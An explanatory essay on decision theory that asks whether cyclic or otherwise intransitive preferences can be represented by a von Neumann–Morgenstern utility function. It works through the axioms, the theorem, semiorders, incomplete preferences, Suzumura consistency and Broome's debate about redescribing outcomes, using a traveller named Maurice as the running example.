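# Can Intransitive Preferences Be Represented by a von Neumann–Morgenstern Utility Function?

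## Preferences, lotteries and what it means to represent them

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes a person prefers. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences such numbers can represent when the choices include gambles as well as certain outcomes. One of their conditions is transitivity: someone who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, also ranks x at least as high as z. Preferences that break this condition are intransitive. Can a von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utility function still represent them?

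Maurice, a traveller in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, picks Rome over the mountains because the mountains frighten him. He picks home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains over home because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay. If A is home, B is Rome and C is the mountains, Maurice picks A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Some people hold that Maurice has no utility function, since three numbers cannot each be larger than the next in a cycle. Others hold that everyone has one, because some function will match whatever a person does if it takes in the circumstances of the choice as well as the destination. Still others doubt that Maurice has preferences among the three places at all. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in this direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), he compared "preferred to" with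 "longer than" and thought that both must be transitive to mean anything.

Part of this disagreement is about words. "Preference", "utility function" and "represent" each have a narrow technical sense and several loose ones, so people can easily prove a claim in the narrow sense and then defend it in a loose one.

### Preference relations and menus

A preference relation describes how an agent ranks any two options. The usual starting point is weak preference, written x ≽ y, which means that the agent ranks x at least as high as y. The agent strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. The agent is indifferent between them, written x ∼ y, when x ≽ y and y ≽ x both hold.

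Fishburn's *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* (1988) instead starts from strict preference and counts an agent as indifferent whenever they strictly prefer neither option. Someone who cannot compare the destruction of the Giza pyramids with the extinction of the giant panda has a gap in their weak preferences. Fishburn's definition treats this person as indifferent, so any problem the gap causes appears as a failure of transitivity.

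A menu is the set of options available on one occasion. Maurice has faced three menus of two options each. A preference relation covers only pairs of options, so it doesn't specify what he would choose from a menu of all three destinations.

Maurice's pattern is a preference cycle, a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start. Cycles are the strongest form of intransitivity. A milder form appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, where the first has no sugar and each later cup has one more grain than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between adjacent cups, so a drinker may be indifferent between the cups in every adjacent pair and still prefer the first cup to the last. That drinker violates transitivity without having a cycle of strict preferences.

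### Lotteries, and two kinds of representation

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. One might carry a 50% chance of $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. A sure outcome counts as a lottery too, with all the probability in one place. Given a utility function u on outcomes, the expected utility of a lottery is the average of its utilities weighted by their probabilities:

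EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

If u were the number of dollars, the lottery above would have an expected utility of 180. But u need not equal the dollar amount, or have anything to do with money.

A representation of a preference relation is a numerical function from which the relation can be recovered by a stated rule. The simplest rule is that x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y), and a function that satisfies it is called an ordinal utility function. With finitely many options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete (the agent can rank every pair) and transitive. Preferences of this kind put the options in order, perhaps with some ties, so the options can be given numbers in the same order.

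Ordinal utilities represent only the order of someone's preferences. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, then 3, 2 and 1 will do as utilities, and so will 100, 0 and −8. This is a problem when outcomes depend on chance, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows with an example. One coin flip leads to outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, another to outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first flip looks better. If the 5 is raised to 10, the order of the four outcomes stays the same, so the new numbers represent the preferences equally well. But the second average is now 5, and the second flip looks better. The instruction to maximise expected utility therefore has no definite meaning when utilities are only ordinal.

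Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other economists concluded that utility could never be more than ordinal, because the only evidence for it was people's choices, which reveal only an order. In 1926 Frank Ramsey realized that choices between lotteries could reveal more, and von Neumann later rediscovered this. A VNM utility function therefore has to meet a stricter condition than an ordinal one. For every pair of lotteries L and M, L ≽ M must hold exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

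### The four axioms

On the standard account, the preferences that can meet that demand are those that satisfy four conditions. The versions below roughly follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), with x, y and z standing for any lotteries, including sure outcomes.

1. Completeness: either x ≽ y or y ≽ x. An agent who can rank any two investment portfolios, or call them equal, satisfies it for portfolios.
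2. Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk also prefers tea to milk.
3. Continuity: if x ≽ y ≽ z, then for some probability p the agent is indifferent between y and a lottery that yields x with probability p and z otherwise. Some mixture of Rome and a week in the office is exactly as good as a weekend at the lake.
4. Independence: for any z and any probability p above zero, x ≽ y exactly when a p chance of x (otherwise z) is at least as good as a p chance of y (otherwise z). Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers "tea on heads, milk on tails" to "coffee on heads, milk on tails".

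Some presentations, including *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, add a fifth condition, which requires an agent to be indifferent between a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries and the one-stage lottery with the same overall chances of each final prize. Others build this into the definition of a lottery.

All four axioms can be disputed. Many people say they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for $10, which would violate continuity. Yet the same people will risk crossing a road to pick up a $10 note. Fishburn thinks continuity is assumed less because rationality requires it than because representing preferences with real numbers does. Without it, real numbers may not be able to capture the order of the preferences.

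In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a counterexample to independence that is harder to explain away. One of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn at random. The first choice is between a certain $2,400 and a gamble in which ticket 1 pays nothing, tickets 2 to 34 pay $2,500 and the rest pay $2,400. Many people take the certain $2,400. The second choice is the same, except that tickets 35 to 100 now pay nothing in both options. Many of the same people now prefer the gamble. Under independence, this change should not affect their preference, because it is identical in both options.

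That pair of choices contains no cycle. Transitivity is necessary for a VNM utility function but far from sufficient. A person can have transitive preferences, represented by an ordinal utility function, and still have no VNM utility function.

### The theorem, and a utility function built from one answer

According to the VNM theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected u is at least as high. Any agent who satisfies the axioms therefore has such a utility function. The converse, which bears on Maurice, is that any agent with such a function satisfies all four axioms, so an agent who violates any of them has no such function.

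The first direction is easiest to see in a case. Suppose that Maurice has a sister who ranks the same three destinations in a line: home (a) above Rome (b) above the mountains (c). Set u(a) = 1 and u(c) = 0. These two numbers are arbitrary, like the choice of 100 and 0 for the boiling and freezing points of water. To place Rome, offer her Rome for certain against a lottery between home and the mountains, and vary the odds until she is indifferent. Say this happens at a 60% chance of home and a 40% chance of the mountains. Then

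u(b) = 0.6 × u(a) + 0.4 × u(c) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

Given the axioms, that one answer fixes her preferences over every lottery on the three destinations. An even chance of home or the mountains has expected utility 0.5, so she prefers Rome. An even chance of Rome or the mountains has expected utility 0.3, so she prefers it to a 25% chance of home and a 75% chance of the mountains, which has expected utility 0.25. The same method can assign a utility to a fourth destination that she likes better than home. If she is indifferent between home for certain and an even chance of the new place or the mountains, the new place must have utility 2, since half of 2 is 1, the utility of home.

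The general proof, which Fishburn gives from a slightly different set of axioms due to Jensen, applies this procedure to all lotteries. It starts with two lotteries, one strictly better than the other, as the ends of a scale. Each lottery r between them is as good as some mixture of the two ends, and the chance of the better end in that mixture is the number for r. If r gets a higher number than s, then r is as good as its mixture, which is better than the mixture for s, which is as good as s. Transitivity then implies that r is better than s. Independence ensures that the number for a mixture of r and s is the average of their two numbers, weighted by their chances in the mixture. The last step extends the scale to lotteries beyond the two ends.

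The theorem also has a uniqueness clause. If u represents the preferences, so does any function au + b with a greater than zero, and no other function on the outcomes does. Multiplying the sister's utilities by 4 and adding 1 changes the values of home, Rome and the mountains from 1, 0.6 and 0 to 5, 3.4 and 1, but leaves every ranking of lotteries the same. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is the same kind of change, since it multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32. "Twice the utility" is meaningless because shifting the zero point changes the ratio. But Rome lies 60% of the way from the mountains to home with either set of utilities, and such a proportion is not meaningful in an ordinal utility function.

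### What the numbers are not

The 60% describes the sister's preferences over lotteries. It doesn't mean that her enjoyment of Rome is three-fifths of the way up from the mountains. An older tradition, going back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, did treat utility as something like a measure of feeling, and Fishburn distinguishes it from the VNM approach. On the older approach, you find the sum whose value is midway between $0 and $100 by asking someone for the amount x at which they prefer $100 to x just as strongly as they prefer x to $0. On the VNM approach, you ask which sure sum they would find exactly as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Someone could answer $40 to both questions, but neither theory requires the answers to match, and where they differ, the two utility functions can rank the same gambles differently.

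The economist William Baumol called VNM utility "the cardinal utility which is ordinal" because its intervals are meaningful even though it is derived only from comparisons between lotteries. By Fishburn's account, economists took about a decade to understand this, and several wished that von Neumann and Morgenstern had chosen a word other than "utility". VNM utilities also don't allow comparisons between people. Two travellers with identical preferences over all lotteries can have identical utility functions, even if one would love to visit Rome and the other merely considers it the least bad option.

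### Three readings of the theorem

People put the theorem to at least three uses, and each needs a premise from outside it.

One use of a utility function is to describe choice. If preferences are just dispositions to choose, as the economists' "revealed preference" theory has it, then completeness is almost guaranteed, because a person who has to pick one of two options will pick one. The utility function then summarizes what someone would choose. Whether a given person's choices fit the axioms is an empirical question that a proof cannot settle.

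The theorem is also used as a standard of rationality. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lays out the argument. First, a rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms. Second, by the theorem, some function u represents those preferences, and the agent ranks lotteries by expected u. Third, u is the agent's true utility function. Therefore, a rational agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Only the second step is mathematics. Someone who thinks Maurice is perfectly reasonable can accept the whole proof and reject the first step, so anyone who thinks him irrational needs a separate argument for transitivity.

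The step about a "true" utility function belongs to the third use, as a claim about the mind. Those whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls psychological realists take utility to be a real quantity, such as strength of desire, while formalists take it to be a convenient way of writing preferences down. Realists disagree about what counts as evidence of utility. Some think that an agent's preferences define the agent's utilities, so on their view Maurice, whose preferences yield no function, has no utilities. Others allow independent evidence, such as introspection. They can consistently hold that Maurice wants each of the three destinations to a definite degree and that his choices don't reflect this, but they can't use the theorem to find out what those degrees are.

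## Why cyclic preferences have no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function

Suppose that Maurice did have a VNM utility function u. For a sure outcome, expected utility is the same as utility. He prefers home (a) to Rome (b), so u(a) must be greater than u(b). He prefers Rome to the mountains (c), so u(b) must be greater than u(c). And he prefers the mountains to home, so u(c) must be greater than u(a). Together these give

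u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(a)

and u(a) would have to be greater than itself. No real number is, so Maurice has no VNM utility function.

The argument works for a cycle of any length, even if only one preference in the cycle is strict. If Maurice were indifferent between home and Rome and between Rome and the mountains, but still preferred the mountains to home, the utilities would have to satisfy u(a) = u(b) = u(c) > u(a), which is impossible. A cycle of pure indifference creates no contradiction, because all three destinations can have the same utility.

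### Other theories that the proof excludes

The proof relies only on the transitivity of the order of the real numbers, not on probabilities, averages, independence or continuity. It therefore also rules out an ordinal utility function for Maurice, since, as Tversky noted in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), ordinal utility requires transitivity too. Belavkin (2014), in *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information*, starts from the function and shows that ranking options by any real-valued function gives complete and transitive preferences. No such function can therefore produce Maurice's choices.

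Replacing single numbers with lists of numbers doesn't help either. Fishburn explains that when preferences violate continuity but satisfy the other axioms, each lottery can have a list of utilities that the agent compares in dictionary order, where the first entry decides and later entries only break ties. Someone who would accept no risk of death for any amount of money could rank lotteries this way. But dictionary order is also transitive, so it can't represent cyclic preferences.

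Some theories give up independence in order to allow for choices like those in Allais's example. One of them is rank-dependent utility, which economists developed in the 1980s. It applies a weighting function w to the chance of getting at least a given amount. For outcomes x₁ to xₙ, listed from worst to best, the value of a lottery L is

V(L) = u(x₁) + [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] × w(chance of at least x₂) + … + [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)] × w(chance of xₙ)

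If w leaves every probability unchanged, this is ordinary expected utility. Suppose u is the number of dollars and w(p) = p^1.2, which slightly lowers every probability between 0 and 1. In Allais's first choice, the certain $2,400 has a value of 2,400. The gamble has a 99% chance of at least $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, so its value is 2,400 × 0.99^1.2 + 100 × 0.33^1.2, or about 2,398, and the certain sum is narrowly preferred. In the second choice, a 34% chance of $2,400 has a value of about 658 and a 33% chance of $2,500 about 661, so the chance of $2,500 is preferred. No VNM utility function can represent both preferences.

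Rank-dependent utility still can't represent Maurice's preferences, because it ranks options by a single value V, which leads to the same contradiction as u. Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, weights gains and losses separately but also gives each lottery one value, as long as the reference point that separates gains from losses stays fixed. To avoid the contradiction, a theory has to change how it describes the options from one menu to the next or use a function that takes two options at a time, and neither change gives Maurice a VNM utility function over his three destinations.

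### Intransitive indifference

Milder violations of transitivity preserve more of the utility function. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) deals with people who cannot discriminate perfectly between utilities, so their indifference is intransitive. In Luce's version of the coffee example, 401 cups contain from one to five cubes' worth of sugar, in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The drinker is indifferent between neighbouring cups but prefers the first cup to the last. A VNM utility function would have to give neighbouring cups, and hence all 401, the same utility, while giving the first cup more than the last.

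The solution is to keep the numbers and change the rule for reading preferences from them:

x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + t

Here the threshold t is the largest difference in utility that the agent fails to notice. If u is minus the number of cubes and t is half a cube, the drinker is indifferent between 1 cube and 1.4, and between 1.4 and 1.8, but prefers 1 to 1.8. Preferences with this structure are semiorders. According to *Partial representations of orderings* (2024), the threshold formula, known as a Scott–Suppes representation, is the usual way to represent semiorders, though some semiorders on infinite sets don't have one.

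*Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* treats the standard transitive model as an idealization that sets the just-noticeable difference to zero. That seems to fit the coffee drinker, whose tastes have a clear direction but who can't detect small differences. It doesn't fit Maurice, because with a threshold t his cycle would require u(a) > u(b) + t > u(c) + 2t > u(a) + 3t, which is stricter than the original inequalities.

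Not every case of intransitive indifference fits a fixed threshold. Fishburn imagines a member of a planning board who thinks that $200,000 is the right budget for a playground, and who likes other sums less the further they are from it. She prefers $191,000 to $190,000, and $205,000 to $206,000. But she finds comparisons across the peak difficult, and is indifferent between $191,000 and $206,000 and between $190,000 and $205,000. Writing the sums in thousands, her two strict preferences require

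u(191) + u(205) > u(190) + u(206) + 2t

while her two indifferences require the left side to be no greater than the right. No choice of u and t satisfies both.

### Incomplete preferences

Perhaps the board member can't compare $191,000 and $206,000, rather than finding them equally good. In that case her preferences are incomplete. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's for such agents. Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, even as a standard of rationality.

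One way to represent an incomplete preference relation is to use several VNM utility functions and count one lottery as weakly preferred to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function. Take Maurice's sister, who ranks home above Rome above the mountains. Suppose she can no longer name the exact chance of home, with the mountains otherwise, that is as good as Rome. She knows only that Rome is better than a 30% chance and worse than a 60% chance. We can represent her preferences with two utility functions that both assign 1 to home and 0 to the mountains, but assign Rome 0.3 and 0.6 respectively. A 70% chance of home has a higher expected utility than Rome under both functions, so she prefers it. A 50% chance is higher than Rome under only the first function and lower under the second, so she has no preference between them.

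Fishburn's definition counts such gaps as indifference, so she would be indifferent between Rome and a 50% chance of home, and also between Rome and a 40% chance of home, while preferring the 50% chance to the 40% chance.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that the approach works whenever the prizes form a compact metric space, such as all sums from $0 to $100. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, proved a version for any finite or countably infinite set of outcomes and lotteries with finitely many prizes. Such a set of utility functions exists if and only if the preferences are transitive, satisfy independence and a continuity condition, and rank every lottery at least as high as itself. This equivalence no longer holds with uncountably many outcomes. Leonetti suggests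 that the functions might belong to one person who is unsure of their future tastes, or to several people whose interests a public policy has to serve.

A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences but not cyclic ones. If every function in the set gives a at least as much as b, and b at least as much as c, then every function gives a at least as much as c, so the agent can't strictly prefer c to a. *Partial representations of orderings* concludes that the method is not useful for intransitive relations in general.

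### Expected utility with Suzumura consistency

The results on sets of utilities drop completeness but keep transitivity. In *Expected utility without full transitivity*, Bossert and Suzumura (2014) replaced transitivity with a weaker condition that Suzumura introduced in 1976: if a chain of weak preferences leads from x to y, the agent does not strictly prefer y to x.

Transitivity is stronger than Suzumura consistency. If an agent has a ≽ b and b ≽ c, transitivity requires a ≽ c, while Suzumura consistency only rules out c ≻ a, so the agent may leave a and c unranked. The two conditions are equivalent for an agent who ranks every pair, because such an agent must have c ≻ a if it doesn't have a ≽ c.

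Bossert and Suzumura consider lotteries over a finite set of at least three outcomes, and pick two outcomes to serve as the ends of a scale. For Maurice's sister these could again be home and the mountains. Besides Suzumura consistency, they assume that

- every lottery is exactly as good as some home-or-mountains lottery;
- among home-or-mountains lotteries, a higher chance of home is better;
- if two lotteries each have such an equivalent, a mixture of the two is as good as the same mixture of their equivalents.

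An agent satisfies these conditions if and only if they rank home-or-mountains lotteries by the chance of home and there is a utility function U, equal to 1 for home and 0 for the mountains, with three properties. First, the agent is indifferent between any given lottery and the home-or-mountains lottery whose chance of home equals the given lottery's expected U. Second, if the agent is indifferent between two lotteries, those lotteries have equal expected U. Third, if the agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has the higher expected U.

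Suppose the sister is indifferent between Rome and a 60% chance of home, and prefers a 60% chance of home to a 50% chance. Transitivity would require her to prefer Rome to the 50% chance, but this theory allows her to have no view about that pair. She cannot prefer the 50% chance to Rome, because a chain of weak preferences leads from Rome through the 60% chance to the 50% chance. She also cannot be indifferent between Rome and the 50% chance, because a chain would then lead from the 50% chance through Rome to the 60% chance, which she strictly prefers to the 50% chance.

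Suzumura consistency also excludes the coffee drinker as Luce describes him, even though Bossert and Suzumura cite the coffee example as a reason not to assume that indifference is transitive. He is indifferent between neighbouring cups, which creates a chain of weak preferences from the last cup back to the first, yet he strictly prefers the first to the last. He satisfies the condition only if he treats neighbouring cups as unranked instead of equally good. The theory allows missing preferences, but it rules out conflicting ones just as transitivity does.

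Bossert and Suzumura apply the theory to a version of Allais's example. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If $5 million has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires the utility of $1 million to be above 10/11, and the second requires it to be below 10/11. (The paper misprints this as 1/11 in both places, which doesn't affect the argument.) An agent with incomplete preferences could hold one of these preferences and leave the other pair unranked. Bossert and Suzumura concede that this doesn't help anyone who insists on both preferences even when allowed to call a pair incomparable.

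Suzumura had also proved in 1976 that an agent's preferences can be extended to a complete, transitive ranking, without reversing any existing preference, if and only if they satisfy his condition. Maurice's preferences are already complete, but they violate the condition because the chain from home through Rome leads to the mountains, and he strictly prefers the mountains to home.

### What a one-way function can do

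If an agent strictly prefers x to y, then u(x) is greater than u(y), but u(x) can be greater even when the agent has no such preference, so the function u does not fully determine the agent's preferences. Decision theorists call this a one-way representation. Aumann's 1962 theory represented incomplete preferences this way, but one of its theorems was false as stated, and his 1964 correction added stronger assumptions.

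A one-way function u is a reliable guide to choice. The agent never strictly prefers another option on a menu to the one with the highest u, since any preferred option would have a higher u. For the coffee drinker, minus the amount of sugar is a one-way function, so the drinker will never strictly prefer another cup on the menu to the one with the least sugar.

But the function doesn't determine the drinker's preferences. It also fits a second drinker who can tell neighbouring cups apart. Any function fits a third who is indifferent between all 401 cups, because he has no strict preferences for it to contradict. Bossert and Suzumura quote Dubra and colleagues' complaint that Aumann's approach doesn't characterize the preferences in question.

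Even this weak requirement rules out cycles, because the original proof assumed only that a strictly preferred option gets a higher number. With finitely many options, cycles are the only obstacle. Without them, we can build a one-way function by giving the highest number to the options with no strictly preferred alternative, the next highest to those with no strictly preferred alternative among the options left, and so on. This procedure can't begin for Maurice, because for each of the three destinations there is another he prefers.

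For lotteries, Fishburn gives conditions under which a one-way function can also take the form of an expected utility. One is that if an agent prefers p to q and r to s, they also prefer any mixture of p and r to the same mixture of q and s. This condition rules out cycles even without assuming transitivity. Maurice prefers home to Rome, Rome to the mountains, and the mountains to home. If he satisfied the condition, combining these preferences in equal parts would make him strictly prefer an equal chance of the three destinations to that same lottery, which is impossible.

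| Kind of failure | Example | Representation that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Intransitive indifference with a fixed threshold | The coffee drinker | One function and a threshold: x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + t |
| Incomplete but transitive preferences | The sister who can place Rome only between 0.3 and 0.6 | A set of VNM utility functions: L ≽ M exactly when all of them give L at least as high an expected utility |
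| Gaps that break transitivity, with Suzumura consistency intact | The sister who equates Rome with a 60% chance of home but can't compare it with a 50% chance | Under Bossert and Suzumura's other conditions, a function that gives the home-or-mountains equivalent of every lottery and is otherwise one-way |
| Intransitive indifference that no fixed threshold fits, without a strict cycle | The planning board member | A one-way function: x ≻ y implies u(x) > u(y) |
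| A cycle of strict preferences | Maurice | No function that gives each option a single value |

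## Redescribing the options so that the cycle disappears

Maurice is happy to stay home when the alternative is Rome, but not when the alternative is the mountains, because then he would feel like a coward. So perhaps "home" is too coarse a name for what he chooses. If we split it into two outcomes, his three choices fit one ranking:

home (having turned down Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ the mountains ≻ home (having turned down the mountains)

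This ranking has no cycle, and utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 represent it. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, takes the case from *Weighing Goods* (1991) by the philosopher John Broome. Broome saw a problem with this solution. If Maurice can split staying at home into two options, everyone else can split their options too, and no pattern of choices will count as intransitive.

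### Alaska, Boston and California

Peter de Blanc (2009), in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that a utility function can depend on any feature of a possible future, not only on the agent's own experiences in it. In the comments, a reader called Tim claimed that a utility function can describe what an agent does even if its preferences are intransitive. He wrote that an agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might drive in circles and waste energy, but still has a utility function, just a less simple one. Another reader, Cyan, replied that a utility function normally assigns real numbers to states of the world, and the number for A can't be greater than the number for B, B's greater than C's, and C's greater than A's.

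Tim then supplied an example. His agent prefers to be in Alaska when it is in Boston, in Boston when it is in California, and in California when it is in Alaska. A utility function for this agent can take two inputs, the destination and the current place:

u(Alaska, from Boston) = u(Boston, from California) = u(California, from Alaska) = 1

Every other combination gets 0. An agent that maximises this function drives from Boston to Alaska to California and back to Boston for ever.

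Nobody in the thread showed that such a function was impossible. The critics said that it represents different preferences. On the usual definition, someone who prefers Alaska to Boston picks Alaska from those two wherever they happen to be, while Tim's agent was only said to prefer Alaska when it is in Boston. One critic then described an agent that is in Alaska throughout. If it can stay or go to Boston, it stays. If it can stay or go to California, it goes to California. If it has to leave for one of the two, it goes to Boston. The current place is the same each time, so Tim's kind of function would need

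u(Alaska, from Alaska) > u(Boston, from Alaska) > u(California, from Alaska) > u(Alaska, from Alaska)

which is the original contradiction again.

Tim answered by letting the utilities also depend on the menu. When the options are Alaska and California, California gets a utility of 1, and when they are Boston and California, Boston gets 1. The critic objected that the point of a utility function is to describe preferences without mentioning a particular menu. Tim thought that a model of human choices has to include the menu because those choices depend on it. By the end, the critic had no objection in principle to including the menu in the description of the options, but still held that this was not standard usage and that Cyan's original claim was correct.

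I think the critics are right about the terminology, since a function on nine combinations of destination and starting point is not a function on three places. But Tim's two functions also differ in an important way, because the one that depends on the current place can fail, as the agent in Alaska shows, while the one that depends on the menu can't.

### A utility function for any choices at all

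To see why, write (x, S) for the outcome of getting option x from menu S, and suppose that the agent picks exactly one option, C(S), from each menu. Define

u(x, S) = 1 if x = C(S), and 0 otherwise

An agent facing menu S can only get outcomes tagged with S. Of these, only the one the agent picks has a utility of 1. Maximising u therefore reproduces every choice, whatever those choices are. If the agent's choices also vary with the weather, we can add the weather to the tag.

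We first need to know which of the three destinations Maurice would choose if all were available. Suppose he would pick Rome. Then his utilities are as follows.

| Menu | Home | Rome | Mountains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | 1 | 0 | – |
| Rome or the mountains | – | 1 | 0 |
| Home or the mountains | 0 | – | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Three destinations have become nine outcomes. Each of n options belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ menus, but one of those menus contains only that option and so involves no choice. That leaves n·2ⁿ⁻¹ − n tagged outcomes, or 5,110 for ten options, compared with ten values for an ordinary utility function.

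The function's size is harder to justify because we learn nothing new about the agent's choices from it. Its 5,110 values consist of 1,013 ones, which mark what the agent picks from each of the 1,013 menus, and 4,097 zeros, so we have to know all the choices before we can write it down.

Menu tags also allow every possible pattern of choice. With three destinations, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways to choose from the four menus. An ordinary utility function without ties allows only six, one for each order of the destinations. So if Maurice's sister picks home over Rome and Rome over the mountains, an ordinary function implies that she will pick home over the mountains, and home from all three. If she doesn't, that function doesn't represent her choices. With menu tags, even after watching Maurice choose from every pair, we could fill in the last row of the table in any of three ways consistent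 with what we had seen.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about expected utility theory as a whole: if redescribing the options can make any preferences consistent, the theory is useless as a standard of rationality. Some theorists respond by limiting how we may describe the options. Others, such as Francesco Guala, accept the result and treat the theory as a way of organising an agent's beliefs and desires, not as a test of rationality. On Guala's view, Maurice has a utility function, but we learn nothing about him from knowing this.

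### Comparisons that nobody can face

So far the function only has to match choices from menus. A VNM utility function also has to rank every lottery over the tagged outcomes, and the ones and zeros rank them poorly. Suppose a man prefers $2 to $1, and prefers losing a finger to losing a hand. Gaining $2 and losing a finger each get a utility of 1, because he chose each from its menu. If these were his VNM utilities, he would be indifferent between gaining $2 and losing a finger.

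We could use more sensible numbers, but any numbers will do as long as the chosen option has the highest on its own menu. His choices from those two menus therefore don't constrain the gap between the numbers for the $2 and the finger. To determine that gap, we need his preferences between outcomes from different menus.

These preferences are peculiar because Maurice's choices cannot reveal all of them. Consider his simpler list of four outcomes: Rome, the mountains, home having turned down Rome, and home having turned down the mountains. He can show by his choices that he prefers home having turned down Rome to Rome, Rome to the mountains, and the mountains to home having turned down the mountains. But he cannot choose between the mountains and home having turned down Rome, because if the mountains are the alternative to home, staying home means turning down the mountains.

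Broome calls a preference practical if the person could act on it. Transitivity requires Maurice to prefer home-having-turned-down-Rome to the mountains, but this preference is nonpractical. He could never face a choice between the two, so his choices cannot show that he violates the requirement. His three practical preferences now connect the four outcomes in a line rather than a loop, so they would be consistent whichever option he chose from each pair. According to Mamou, this is why Broome concluded that, without some limit on redescription, rationality places no constraint on practical preferences.

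Tagging each outcome with the full menu it was chosen from makes nearly all preferences nonpractical, meaning they compare outcomes that could never be offered together. With three options there are nine tagged outcomes, which form 36 pairs, and only six of those pairs have both members on the same menu. With ten options there are about 13 million pairs, of which only 11,520 could come up as a choice.

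Lotteries make this problem worse. To find the sister's utility for Rome, we offered her a choice between Rome and a lottery over home and the mountains. If Maurice takes the same lottery and wins home, he has turned down Rome but accepted a chance of the mountains, so it is unclear whether staying home is cowardly. With strict menu tags, staying home is a new outcome here because it comes from a new menu. A prize tagged with one menu can never appear in a lottery on another, so we can't run the procedure that measures VNM utilities.

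If we can always redescribe the options, nobody can violate independence either. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a popular way to defend the choices in Allais's example. Winning nothing after passing up a certain $2,400 brings more regret than winning nothing when you would probably have won nothing anyway, so we should count these as different outcomes. Once we do, independence no longer links the two choices.

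Whether Maurice has nonpractical preferences depends on what preferences are. If they are dispositions to choose, it is hard to see how he could have any, since there is no choice for him to be disposed to make. If they are attitudes, he may well have some. For example, he could hope that his friend will suggest Rome this year rather than the mountains, so that he can stay home with a clear conscience.

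Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives reasons to doubt that people have many preferences between finely described outcomes. She imagines drinking coffee one morning and tea the next, when she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. If the outcomes are just "coffee" and "tea", she has preferred each to the other, so the description has to mention the meeting. To cover other mornings, it may also have to mention whether she is late, how good the tea is and whether her flatmate is running out of milk. But people explain such choices by citing simple attitudes, such as liking the taste of coffee or wanting to keep calm. Thoma sees no good grounds for thinking that someone who chooses without much reflection also has a preference between two complete descriptions of a morning.

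This doesn't trouble Thoma, who thinks that preferences in decision theory should summarize choices rather than describe mental states. It is a problem for anyone who wants a VNM utility function over thousands of menu-tagged outcomes. If preferences summarize choices, most of the ones the function needs are undefined, and if they are mental states, we would have to attribute millions of them to people who have never thought about them. A function over Maurice's four outcomes is much more plausible, because he cares about cowardice and can tell us so.

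### Broome's limit on redescription

Broome proposes that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also offers a variant in which we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but a rational person must be indifferent between two outcomes unless some difference between them justifies a preference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a buyer who compares cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on beauty. These comparisons could easily produce a cycle. We could remove it by distinguishing "A, chosen over B" from "A, chosen over C", but the buyer gets the same car either way, and it is hard to think of a reason to care which car was rejected.

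The second case is an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. A disease threatens to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will save 200 of them to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody. But when the same programmes are described by the number who will die, most people prefer a two-thirds chance that all 600 die to 400 certain deaths. We could make these preferences consistent by treating "200 saved" and "400 dead" as different outcomes. Broome's rule allows this only if someone can explain why the wording should matter when the same number of people survive.

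Maurice's case is less clear. If it can be rational to mind being a coward, then staying home after turning down the mountains is a separate outcome from staying home after turning down Rome, and he has a consistent ranking. If it can't, the two versions of home are the same outcome and the cycle returns. The variant gives the same result, since he would have to be indifferent between the two versions of home while his other preferences put one above Rome and the other below the mountains. Mamou reads Broome's principles as going against Maurice, but that reading depends on a judgement about cowardice that the rule doesn't supply.

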